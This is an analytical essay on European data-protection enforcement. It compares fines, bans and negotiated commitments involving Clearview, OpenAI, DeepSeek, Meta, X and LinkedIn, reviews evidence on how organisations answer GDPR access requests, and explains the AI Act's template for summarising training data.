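| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.5 million | It had no process to stop keeping data indefinitely, and asked people for more data, including photographs, when they wanted to know if they were in the database |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | It did not inform people and failed to answer a complainant's access request properly |
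| France, October 2022 | €20 million | It limited access to data from the previous 12 months and to two requests a year, and answered some requests only partly or not at all |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | It did not inform people sufficiently and did not answer access requests |

Clearview maintains that it has no business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. There is no public sign that it has paid any of the €90.5 million in EU fines. The CNIL gave it two months to stop collecting data on people in France and delete the data it already had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In 2023 the CNIL added €5.2 million because the company had sent no proof of compliance. Clearview did not file an objection in the Netherlands, so it lost its right to appeal there. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company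 and its managers.

Clearview did appeal in the United Kingdom, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the fine. The company served only foreign law-enforcement and security bodies and their contractors, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the scope of the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, holding that the exemption for foreign states does not protect a private company that sells them a service, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. Both rulings concerned jurisdiction, so neither settled whether the British regulator was right about notice or retention.

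The decisions at least gave the public a detailed account of what Clearview does. A woman in Lyon can read that the company probably has photographs of her, that it collected them without telling her, and that it may not answer properly if she asks. But she cannot find out which photographs it holds, and no regulator has been able to make the company tell her.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's Garante opened an investigation that soon went well beyond the fault. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because the company had not properly informed the people whose data it used. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

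The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) allowed OpenAI to resume if it met nine conditions, two of which concerned the age of users. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined the company, records how OpenAI responded to the other seven.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| A website notice about training, for users and everyone else | A new text in its privacy policy and help centre |
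| A way for non-users to object to training on their data | An online form for people in Europe, and an e-mail address |
| A way to correct false output about a person, or to erase the data if correction was impossible | The same form and address, while it continued to research correction |
| A link to the notice that people could read before registering | Links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
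| A legal basis other than contract for training on users' data | Legitimate interest |
| An opt-out from training for users | An online form |
| An information campaign in the main Italian media, agreed with the Garante | A newspaper interview, advertisements in two newspapers, a web page and plans for a video |

OpenAI reported the website changes on 28 April, 29 days after the ban. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the changes among European regulators' achievements because they altered a product with a vast number of users within weeks.

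The changes were useful but limited for someone in Odile's position. OpenAI's earlier privacy policy had covered only people who used its services. After April 2023, a non-user who thought to look could learn that the company trained on public web pages, and could object, but she could not find out whether it had trained on her own post.

OpenAI had to run a media campaign telling the public that it had probably collected their data for training, and where they could find the notice and ask for erasure. The campaign was meant to reach people who would never look for this information themselves. OpenAI launched it in mid-May without agreeing the content with the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, which objected. After OpenAI offered to add radio and television messages, the Garante replied that the plans were still unlikely to reach the intended audience. It also refused to let the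 campaign use its logo.

### What the fine put on the record

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run another campaign for six months on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers. The decision covers the company's conduct up to the ban and its handling of the first campaign in May 2023.

The Garante's findings on transparency are more detailed than anything else a European regulator has published about notices for language-model training. It found that OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English, even for children, and that new users could not read it before entering their data. In the policy, OpenAI told users that it might use their content to improve or develop its services. The Garante found this too vague, because almost every online company promises to improve its services and few people would take that to mean training a generative model.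 OpenAI gave non-users no information about training.

OpenAI's main defence on non-users was that it had been open about its methods since 2019 in research papers, technical documents and blog posts. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have read them, least of all those who did not use the service. It also pointed out that OpenAI could hardly claim that ChatGPT's success had surprised it while expecting the general public to have been reading its research. I think this is the most useful part of the decision, because it shows that a document can be accurate, public and technically detailed and still fail as a notice to the people it concerns.

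The legal basis for the finding is weaker, because the Garante relied on Article 13, which covers data collected from the person, although a non-user's forum post falls more naturally under Article 14. OpenAI's appeal also cited the disproportionate-effort exception in Article 14(5). On the article's wording, a company that scrapes the web should not be able to rely on that exception if it has not published the required information anywhere, but a court might have had to decide the question.

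During the investigation, OpenAI also told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, the main source for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that it had licensed or produced the rest. It excluded websites with large volumes of personal data, but said it could not exclude all personal information because the model needed it to learn how language works. The Garante concluded that the training might have affected every Italian about whom there was public information online.

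The regulator divided the fine as follows:

- €9 million for failings on legal basis, transparency and age checks;
- €5.68 million for the inadequate media campaign;
- €320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the data breach.

More than a third of the fine was for failing to carry out an order to inform the public. The Garante did not rule on whether legitimate interest can justify training. It treated that question as a continuing matter and referred it to Ireland, along with the question of false output.

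The six-month campaign could have reached people who never open a privacy policy, but OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended it. After the company won in court, the Garante "temporarily removed" the decision from its website. Partly redacted copies are still available elsewhere, but the official page now has only a short removal notice.

### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision on 18 March 2026. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was no longer competent, and did not examine the others. She did not decide whether OpenAI had informed people properly.

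The dispute arose because OpenAI gained a recognised European establishment while the Garante's case was pending. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings three weeks earlier but did not decide the case until November 2024.

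The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before the change, and that only continuing ones fell to the Irish regulator. It said OpenAI had failed to identify a legal basis and inform people before the launch, and that this infringement was complete in November 2022.

The judge rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which pending proceedings move to the new lead authority when a company creates a main establishment in Europe. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that she treated the opinion as authoritative guidance, though not as EU law in its own right. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, and she took "mainly" to mean that it covered finished ones too. She added that competence should not depend on the type of infringement,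 because a court would then have to examine the merits to determine which authority could decide them. Other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the judgment took competence away from Italy without showing how Ireland could have acquired it over conduct that ended before the Irish establishment existed. If Ireland also lacks competence, no regulator can act on that conduct. They consider the law unsettled enough for a reference to the CJEU.

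The GDPR's wording gives them some support. Article 56 gives a lead authority competence over "cross-border processing", which Article 4 defines by reference to a company's establishments in the Union. OpenAI had none in 2022, so its conduct at the launch arguably falls outside the definition. However, the Garante described the processing as cross-border.

The judge's concern for certainty is also reasonable, because it is often hard to say whether an infringement has ended. If a company trained a model in 2022 without telling people and still has not told them, a regulator could describe the failure as finished or continuing. With a date, the company at least knows which regulator it is dealing with.

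The possible gap in enforcement may also be smaller than it first appears. Ireland's regulator can examine OpenAI's current notices and reasons for training on web pages. But OpenAI's failure to tell people in 2022 and early 2023, when many of them first needed to know, may escape enforcement.

The judgment could still influence how companies behave. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If it opened a genuine office in one member state and had it recognised a month before the others reached their decisions, those cases would have to move there. But the company would then have a local regulator and probably assets from which that regulator could collect a fine. Clearview has avoided paying partly because it has no local regulator or assets in the EU.

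The Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. PPC Land (2026) described an appeal as still possible in June, and none appears to have become public since. No other authority has published a decision on ChatGPT's launch, although, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, a representative of one said shortly after the Italian fine that its OpenAI decision was ready and would appear soon.

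### DeepSeek, Replika and Character.AI

The same article is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", and PPC Land calls OpenAI's penalty the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch. Both descriptions are accurate only if they refer to the launch of ChatGPT, because the Garante has fined at least two other providers of generative AI.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has acted against Luka, the American company behind Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. It restricted the service on 2 February 2023, almost two months before it acted against ChatGPT. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for having no proper legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy and no effective age checks. It opened a separate investigation into how the company had developed and trained its model. The fine therefore mainly concerns people who used the chatbot,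 and does not establish what Luka owes people whose data was used to train the model.

The other is Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026) reports that the Garante fined the company €158,000 in July 2026. The regulator's findings included deficient notices, a late assessment of the risks to people and weak protection for children. The company had also been late to appoint an EU representative, which the GDPR generally requires of companies outside the EU that offer services there.

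The Garante has banned DeepSeek but has not fined it. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). The regulator asked the two companies behind it what personal data they used for training, where it came from and, if they had scraped it, how they informed people with and without accounts. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, two days after sending its questions, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

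Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, which considers the company effectively shut out of the Italian market. But the public learned hardly anything about DeepSeek's training set. The questions were good, and OpenAI had answered similar ones to get its service back, but DeepSeek gave up the market instead of answering. The order also covers only the data of people who use the chatbot, so it doesn't help Italians whose old posts DeepSeek may already have used for training.

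### Meta, X and LinkedIn

In May 2024 Meta told European users that it would soon train its AI on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Users could object through a form, but Meta asked them to give reasons. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and in June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

The pause lasted almost a year, during which the Irish regulator obtained the EDPB's opinion on AI models and reviewed Meta's revised plan. Before training began in late May 2025, Meta improved its notices and simplified the objection form. It also agreed to remove some identifying details from the data and to filter the model's output. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the conditions were very different from those Meta first proposed.

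As a result, many account holders received a message about training before it started, with time to object, which no fine against an AI developer has achieved. The messages were less useful to people whom others had mentioned or photographed. People without accounts might have read about the plan in a newspaper, but Meta could not notify them individually.

Negotiation also affected events in Germany, where the Irish regulator's decision not to intervene carried some weight, although it was not a formal ruling that anyone could appeal. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training, and the court refused in May 2025. It found after a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, and noted that the Irish regulator had reached a similar view. Hamburg's authority had begun preparing an urgent order, which Article 66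 of the GDPR allows for up to three months, but dropped it for the sake of a common European approach. The consumer organisation's lawsuit did produce a judgment that lawyers can analyse.

In July 2024, users of X noticed a setting, switched on by default, that allowed the company to train its chatbot Grok on their posts. The Data Protection Commission applied urgently to the Irish High Court in August, the first time a lead authority had used such a power in an AI case. X agreed to suspend the processing and made the undertaking permanent in September, which ended the case.

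The undertaking covered only public posts by European users that X had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024, though headlines suggested it was broader. A user who heard in 2024 that X had permanently stopped could easily have wrongly assumed that this included her later posts. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' posts to train Grok, including whether the company had been transparent about it. In February 2026 it opened another, about sexualised images of real people that Grok had produced. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a published decision yet.

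After discussions with the Irish regulator, LinkedIn announced in September 2025 that from 3 November it would train AI on European members' profiles and public posts, but not their private messages. Members had about six weeks' notice and could opt out by changing a setting that was on by default. The Dutch authority warned that the data could go back to 2003. Somebody who had forgotten an old account might learn of the change too late.

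### Supervision before launch

These three cases are a small part of the Irish regulator's work on AI. In *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, Linkomies gives figures from one of the regulator's deputy commissioners. Between 2021 and 2025, the regulator discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies. AI now accounts for 25% of its engagement with controllers, and 79% of that concerns generative AI.

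The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) explains how this supervision works. The supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, and it aims to identify serious risks before a product reaches Europe, while the company can still change its design. The report counts supervisory engagements by year and type of technology, shows which problems came up most often in the regulator's recommendations, and has chapters on transparency and the right to object.

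Early discussion helps because a notice sent before a company trains a model lets people keep their data out, while a fine two years later leaves it in the weights. Companies may also be more candid about an unfinished product if they do not expect every draft to appear in a decision. But Odile can't learn from totals and common problems what a particular developer proposed to do with her post or what the regulator made it change. She may never learn about a bad plan that the regulator prevented altogether.

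The latest example is the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026. AI agents can carry out tasks in a person's e-mail or messaging account, which requires access to the messages. Several companies had planned to train their models on data their agents extracted from these accounts, but promised not to after talks with the regulator.

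The people at risk include many who have no relationship with the company. If Odile writes to a friend about her landlord and the friend uses an agent, the agent can read her message, even though she has not seen its terms and probably does not know it exists. The regulator called training on such messages "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and declared it incompatible with the GDPR.

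That outcome is valuable, and it came before the training. But the statement does not name the companies, so Odile's friend cannot check whether his provider is one of them, and a journalist cannot compare the commitments with the provider's privacy policy. It is also unclear whether the commitments cover an agent's summaries of a message or only the message itself. The regulator promises to ensure that the companies keep their commitments, but outsiders cannot help it do so.

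Sensitive data is less settled. The regulator has persuaded several companies to promise not to train on such data, including health data, and is still negotiating. It also reminds people that they can opt out of training and encourages them to read the companies' policies, but this is difficult because they don't know which companies it means.

### What each approach leaves behind

Defenders of negotiation can point out that it has produced better practical results than fines have. Meta delayed its training for nearly a year and changed how it informed people. Several companies dropped plans to train on private messages. Clearview has been fined five times and has not obviously changed its practices, and OpenAI's fine is no longer in force. Even in Italy, the changes people noticed came from the temporary ban in 2023 and the talks that followed, and OpenAI had made most of them 18 months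 before the fine.

However, that argument partly compares different kinds of company. Meta and LinkedIn have offices, staff and large revenues in Europe, so they have reason to cooperate with a regulator that could fine them or stop their plans. Clearview has little to lose there. It might have responded better to an invitation to talk, but I doubt it, because it ignored the CNIL's formal request to comply before it was fined.

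The threat of formal action also helps explain why the negotiations succeeded. OpenAI made its changes while a ban was in force, and X gave its undertaking after the regulator went to court. Meta faced complaints in 11 countries. If regulators never carried out such threats, companies might become less willing to make concessions.

Critics of negotiation mostly object that it produces no formal decision setting out the facts and reasoning, which other regulators could apply and courts could correct. In its OpenAI decision, the Garante relied on a 2021 EDPB decision in an Irish case against WhatsApp to show that OpenAI had breached the general principle of transparency as well as the specific duties on notices. The WhatsApp case was partly about how the company informed people who did not use its service, and it ended in a fine of €225 million. A private discussion with WhatsApp could have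 produced a better privacy policy, but the Garante would have had no decision to cite three years later.

The lack of published reasons also makes it harder to judge the regulator. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked at Meta for nearly eight years, as a data protection commissioner, and that noyb called her a lobbyist for the companies she would police. She joined after the negotiations over Meta's training, and there is no evidence that her background has affected an AI case. But suspicions of bias are hard to answer when outsiders cannot see what a company first proposed or why the regulator accepted the final version.

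Formal decisions do not guarantee a lasting public record either. The Rome judgment did not resolve the central questions about notice, and the official copy of the Italian findings is no longer online. Even a correct ruling can come too late to be much help to a person who wants to object before training starts. The disputes over Clearview and OpenAI took years, and in that time the companies built larger databases and newer models.

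Regulators could get more of the benefits of both by publishing what companies promise. Under EU competition law, the European Commission can already accept a company's commitments, make them binding and publish them without finding that the company broke the law. It can then fine the company for breaking those commitments. The GDPR has no equivalent procedure, but a data-protection authority could at least ask for permission to publish as part of the agreement.

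A single page would be enough for the promises about private messages. It could name the company and the product, define which data the company will not use, give the date the promise takes effect and explain how the regulator will check it. Companies would probably object that this reveals unreleased plans. That may justify waiting until the product is on sale, but not keeping the page secret afterwards, when people have to decide whether to connect their e-mail.

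## How well organisations answer requests and inform people

Most organisations that hold personal data in Europe have never trained an AI model, but they have had to send notices and answer requests since May 2018. Their eight-year record is the best evidence of what these duties achieve when the data sits in ordinary databases, where it is much easier to find than in a training set. It looks fairly good in organisations' own accounts, but a good deal worse when researchers send requests and check the answers.

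### How organisations describe their own practice

Each year a group of national authorities examines one subject together, using a shared questionnaire. In 2024 they examined the right of access, and the results are in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025). In 2025 they examined the right to erasure, which the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) covers. A check on the duties to inform people began on 19 March 2026, according to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026).

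| | Access, 2024 | Erasure, 2025 | Notices, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | 30 | 32 | 25 |
| Organisations contacted | 13,893 | 7,943 | No figure yet |
| Organisations that answered | 1,185 (8.5%) | 764 (9.6%) | No figure yet |
| Requests they reported | 74% had ten or fewer in 2023 | About 70% had fewer than ten a year | No figure yet |
| Authorities' view of compliance | About two thirds said average to high | Almost two thirds said average, a few said high | No figure yet |

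The authorities planned to compare their findings on notices in the second half of 2026. The EDPB adopted its report on access in January 2025 and its report on erasure in February 2026, so a report on notices will probably follow in early 2027.

These ratings are probably too favourable to the organisations. Most authorities were only gathering facts, and the organisations mainly described their own practice. Some authorities asked for internal documents to support the answers, but others did not, and a few let organisations reply anonymously. The methods also varied by country. In the check on access, the DPC (2025) sent its questionnaire to 30 Irish organisations, while the Slovenian, Bulgarian and Dutch authorities each contacted thousands.

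More than nine in ten of the organisations contacted did not answer the questionnaire. The EDPB lists possible reasons, including the questionnaire's length, a lack of staff, having no procedure for requests and fear of an investigation. Organisations that ignore their customers' requests also had good reason not to respond.

The low number of requests surprised many authorities, because even large organisations and some that people had complained about reported few. People may not know their rights, or may use them only when they are already in a dispute. Some organisations may also fail to recognise a request, for instance because it goes to customer service and does not mention the GDPR, and so report no requests and no problems.

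Even by their own account, many organisations fell short on access. Some searched only their most commonly used databases. Others sent a copy of their privacy policy instead of information about the person who had asked. A large number gave only the categories of recipients unless the person specifically asked for names, and organisations often described storage periods too generally for people to know how long their own data would be kept. Some refused requests because they suspected the person's motives, but one said it would never call a request excessive because it would have to prove it.

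The check on erasure found similar weaknesses. Seventeen authorities raised concerns about missing, incomplete or outdated procedures, and thirteen found that some organisations told people too little about the right to erasure. Some organisations closed a person's account but kept the data, and considered the request fulfilled. One could not work out separate storage periods for its different activities, so it applied the longest to everything. Others claimed to have anonymised data when they had only masked part of it.

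### What researchers received when they asked

*GDPR* (2020) reports attempts to obtain data from about 341 controllers, nearly all of them among the most visited websites in their category. The researchers could not get it from 36% of the sites. Of the controllers that handled the request, 88.6% met the deadline, and the average time was 16.4 days. Many sent files that were hard to interpret without a guide. Almost half of those that handled the request also had security flaws in how they checked identities or sent the data, so a stranger might have obtained it.

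A prompt answer can still be incomplete. Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023), in *Needle in the Haystack*, tested this by opening accounts with 27 online services, some of them for an invented person. They used the services for a month, recorded everything they did, and then asked for the data. Six services didn't answer, and three more gave unusable answers, such as a download link that expired before anyone could open it. The data was ready after six and a half days on average, but only eight of the 27 services gave answers that seemed complete when checked against the researchers' notes.

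The missing data were often records of what the user had done. AliExpress left out saved products and searches, Instagram left out comments and likes, and Yahoo left out e-mails. Not every gap is a breach. Pöhn and colleagues found no messages in WhatsApp's answer, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it normally cannot read them. They also marked Signal as not answering, although the app is designed to leave almost everything on the user's phone.

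Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, requested their own data from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp in November 2023. Most of their accounts were at least ten years old, and they compared the answers with those from five years earlier. None of the seven met every requirement. Microsoft answered only one of the two users, with a single file about product use, although its privacy policy described collecting voice, location and much other data.

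The most worrying result came from comparing the 2018 and 2023 answers. Amazon's 2023 answer had 44 new files containing data from 2018 or earlier, some of it from 2012. Pöhn and Gruschka concluded that Amazon and Apple had not provided everything in 2018. Someone who received a 2018 answer could not have known it was incomplete without knowing what data the company held.

Storage periods and recipients were weak points here too. The seven companies' privacy policies typically gave no storage period. Apple stated vaguely in its policy that it shares data with others, but left this out of its answers. The two studies provide little evidence on sources, because they tested account holders, who had supplied much of the data themselves. Odile has no account with the developer that copied her forum post, and the source is one of the things she most wants to know.

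An older study comes closer to her position. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), a paper mainly about Californian law, summarises research in which people sent requests to 38 third-party businesses, most of which failed to disclose all the relevant data. It also cites a study in which 58% of 36 organisations were late.

Some requests succeeded. Facebook's answer about the invented user listed activity in other companies' apps, including AliExpress, Zalando and Dropbox. Amazon's answers to real users included records of when they started and stopped reading a book and how fast they read, which few people would have guessed from a privacy policy.

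noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* reports the highest failure rate, with 83.5% of access requests not properly answered. noyb published the figure to oppose the Commission's plan to restrict such requests, and the cases a campaign group handles may be worse than average. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the main problem is people abusing the right.

Whether compliance has improved since 2018 is uncertain. Participants in *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018) sent more than a hundred requests around the time the GDPR took effect, and the researchers found widespread non-compliance. Later studies also found much non-compliance, but they examined different companies and defined a good answer differently. *Chronicling GDPR Transparency Rights in Practice* describes the research as disparate and hard to compare.

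### Requests to AI companies

There appears to be no study of this size on AI developers under the GDPR. The nearest equivalent comes from California, where researchers at UCLA and USC sent requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the replies addressed the specific question about data used to train generative AI. A law clinic submitted a comment asking California's privacy agency to state explicitly that people have a right to this information. The companies may therefore have had some room to argue that the law did not require an answer, and they would have less room in Europe.

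The European evidence consists of individual cases. Olejnik, the security researcher who complained about OpenAI in Poland, asked the company what data it held about him, how it had acquired the data and how it used it. He says he never received a comprehensible response, and that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by stopping ChatGPT from generating text about him. Blocking that text does not explain where the data came from, though it might help someone who wants a false statement removed. The person whose complaint reached the Irish authority through the Netherlands got a fuller answer from OpenAI, but only after 16 months and a regulator's involvement.

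### Complaints and reprimands in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Many were requests for advice, and 3,385 went on to the complaint-handling process. Of the complaints under the GDPR, 1,280 (42%) were about access and 17% were about erasure.

These numbers do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many requests people sent in total. They also partly reflect other conflicts, since the DPC found that most access complaints had another dispute behind them, such as a bad relationship with an employer, an argument about money or poor customer service. The DPC also saw more people using AI tools to write requests and complaints, some of which were inaccurate or invalid as a result. It still criticised organisations for withholding information without explaining which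 exemption they relied on and why.

Irish law now lets the regulator reprimand a company while handling an ordinary complaint. Previously, the regulator had to open a formal inquiry to do so. A reprimand carries no fine, but it puts the breach on record and can count against the company in a later case.

Vodafone received one after a non-customer found that it had added their e-mail address to someone else's account. The person reported the mistake in 2021, but Vodafone did not act on it for two years. To find out who had seen the data, the person sent five access requests in four months to a Vodafone contractor. The contractor never passed them on, and neither company answered. The regulator called this a systemic failure.

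Two companies with users across Europe received reprimands in April and May 2025. Patreon, through which people pay artists and writers, had breached the rules on helping people to use their rights and answering them on time. Yahoo had breached Article 13(2)(a), the rule on stating storage periods in privacy notices. The gap that researchers found in many privacy policies can therefore lead to a formal finding, though Yahoo paid no fine for it, even seven years after the GDPR took effect.

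### What the fines have punished

Regulators have occasionally imposed large fines for poor transparency outside AI.

| Company, authority and fine | What it had left out or obscured | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Google, France, 2019: €50 million | Information about advertising was scattered over several documents, its purposes were vague, and some storage periods were missing | France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020 |
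| WhatsApp, Ireland, 2021: €225 million | Users could not tell which legal basis applied to which use of their data, and non-users learned too little | The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the EDPB's part in the decision as inadmissible in 2022, and WhatsApp appealed |
| Spotify, Sweden, 2023: SEK 58 million (about €5 million) | It supplied people's data on request but did not explain clearly enough how it used the data | Spotify announced an appeal |
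| TikTok, Ireland, 2025: €530 million | Its notice had not named China as a country from which staff could reach users' data | TikTok appealed |

Some of the headline amounts include penalties for other violations. Google's fine also covered invalid consent to personalised advertising. Only €45 million of TikTok's fine was for the notice, and the rest was for the transfers to China themselves. Of the four fines, only Spotify's was for poor answers to access requests, and it came more than four years after noyb complained.

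Smaller organisations have paid much less. The EDPB mentions a Croatian bank fined €146,667 for refusing to give a person a copy of their data. A Dutch recruitment company was fined €6,000 for ignoring requests to delete data.

noyb calculated in January 2025, from data-protection authorities' own statistics for 2018 to 2023, that about 1.3% of their cases led to a fine. That low share doesn't by itself prove that enforcement is weak, since some complaints are unfounded and many companies comply once a regulator writes to them. In the check on erasure, one authority reported that in most of the complaints it handled, the organisation had been right to keep the data.

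Ireland's figures follow a similar pattern. The regulator concluded 2,569 complaints in 2025 and issued ten final decisions. Its fines for the year totalled €530,773,000, all but €773,000 of which came from the TikTok case. With 295 staff and a budget of about €29 million, it could hardly investigate each of the 1,280 access complaints in depth.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, but companies have not paid all of it. An Irish court must confirm a fine before the money goes to the state, and a company can delay this for years by appealing. Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok have all contested large Irish fines. The DPC keeps none of the money, so collecting more would not pay for more investigators.

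### Vague rules or rare enforcement?

Organisations might comply poorly because the rules are too vague to follow, or because they can usually ignore them without much risk.

The check on erasure provides the best evidence that the rules are vague enough for an organisation to get them wrong in good faith. More than a dozen authorities saw organisations misapply or struggle with the exceptions to the right. Multiple organisations asked for clearer guidance on anonymisation. Storage periods depend on a complicated mix of tax, employment and commercial laws, and the EDPB accepts that it may need to explain how quickly organisations must delete data from back-up copies.

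But compliance was also weak where the rule was clear. The CJEU ruled on naming recipients in Austrian Post in January 2023, yet in 2024 many organisations still gave only categories of recipients unless someone asked for names. The one-month deadline and the requirement to say something about storage also need no interpretation. Vodafone's contractor failed to forward five letters, which more guidance would not have prevented.

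Ignorance of the law explains some poor responses to requests better than vague rules or little fear of fines. Ausloos and Dewitte, who studied access before the GDPR applied, blamed poor results on a lack of awareness, organisation, motivation and harmonisation. The GDPR has since harmonised much of the law by replacing national rules. The authorities' checks suggest that awareness and organisation are still a problem, especially at small organisations that rarely get requests and have nobody trained to answer them. Templates and training would probably help these organisations more than fines.

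That explanation does not work for Amazon, Apple or Microsoft, which have lawyers, engineers and years of practice. For companies like these, the evidence better supports rare enforcement as the explanation. They save effort by leaving out a storage period or an old file, the person asking will often not notice, and a regulator is unlikely to fine them.

The checks also provide a little evidence that formal powers change behaviour. In the check on erasure, nine authorities investigated formally, and every organisation they contacted answered. Among the authorities that sent voluntary questionnaires, four of those that contacted the most organisations got answers from between 0.6% and 14% of them. The comparison is rough because each formal investigation covered only a few organisations, and completing a regulator's questionnaire is easier than searching every database for one person's data.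 A better test would send identical requests to a group of companies before and after a regulator fined one of them.

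## Public summaries of training data compared with individual rights

Odile can use her right of access only if she knows which company to ask, and many organisations give incomplete answers. Two newer laws, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, instead require developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, which anyone can read without asking. The summary covers all training data, not just personal data, but the developer does not have to tell any particular person whether it used theirs.

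### The AI Act's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. These models can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their products. Developers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission issued the template in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Developers that give their models away under open-source licences must also complete it.

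The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests exercise their rights. The Commission discusses copyright holders first, but it also expects summaries to support data-protection rights by putting information about scraped pages and user data in one place. It adds that a summary does not replace the notices the GDPR requires.

| Part of the template | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
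|---|---|---|
| General information | Its contact details; the model's name and release date; the kinds of data, with a size range for each; the latest collection date; the languages | Exact sizes, and the proportions in which it mixed its sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link | The names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for which kinds of data | The rightsholders' names and the works |
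| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the collection period; the types of site; a list of the top domains | Smaller domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and which products | The number of users and the age of the data |
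| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it | The prompts and the generated texts |
| Other sources | A description, for instance of data from paid human workers | Names of suppliers |
| Processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | Details of its filters |

The size ranges are very broad. For text, the developer chooses among less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Two datasets in the middle range could differ in size by a factor of 10,000. Open Future, a European digital-policy group, had proposed exact figures. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the AI Office adopted much of the group's framework but made it less detailed.

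A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same kind that the developer used. A developer that took 5 trillion tokens from public datasets would have to name only those with more than 150 billion tokens. A dataset of only Odile's forum would never be that large.

The list of domains would help her most. A domain is the main part of a web address, such as example.com. The developer ranks the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%, so a company that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up with the same crawl would list 1,000.

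MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The rule is better read as covering the top 10% of all scraped domains, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it that way and the rule for small companies also counts domains. Another conceivable reading would allow a shorter list, with developers stopping once the listed domains account for 10% of the content, which a few hundred very large sites might do.

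Even the longer list has a large gap, because it covers only what the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. The template treats Common Crawl's archive as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there can name the archive and list no domains.

### Dates and enforcement

The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027, and can leave gaps if they explain why they could not recover the information. A developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it continues training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

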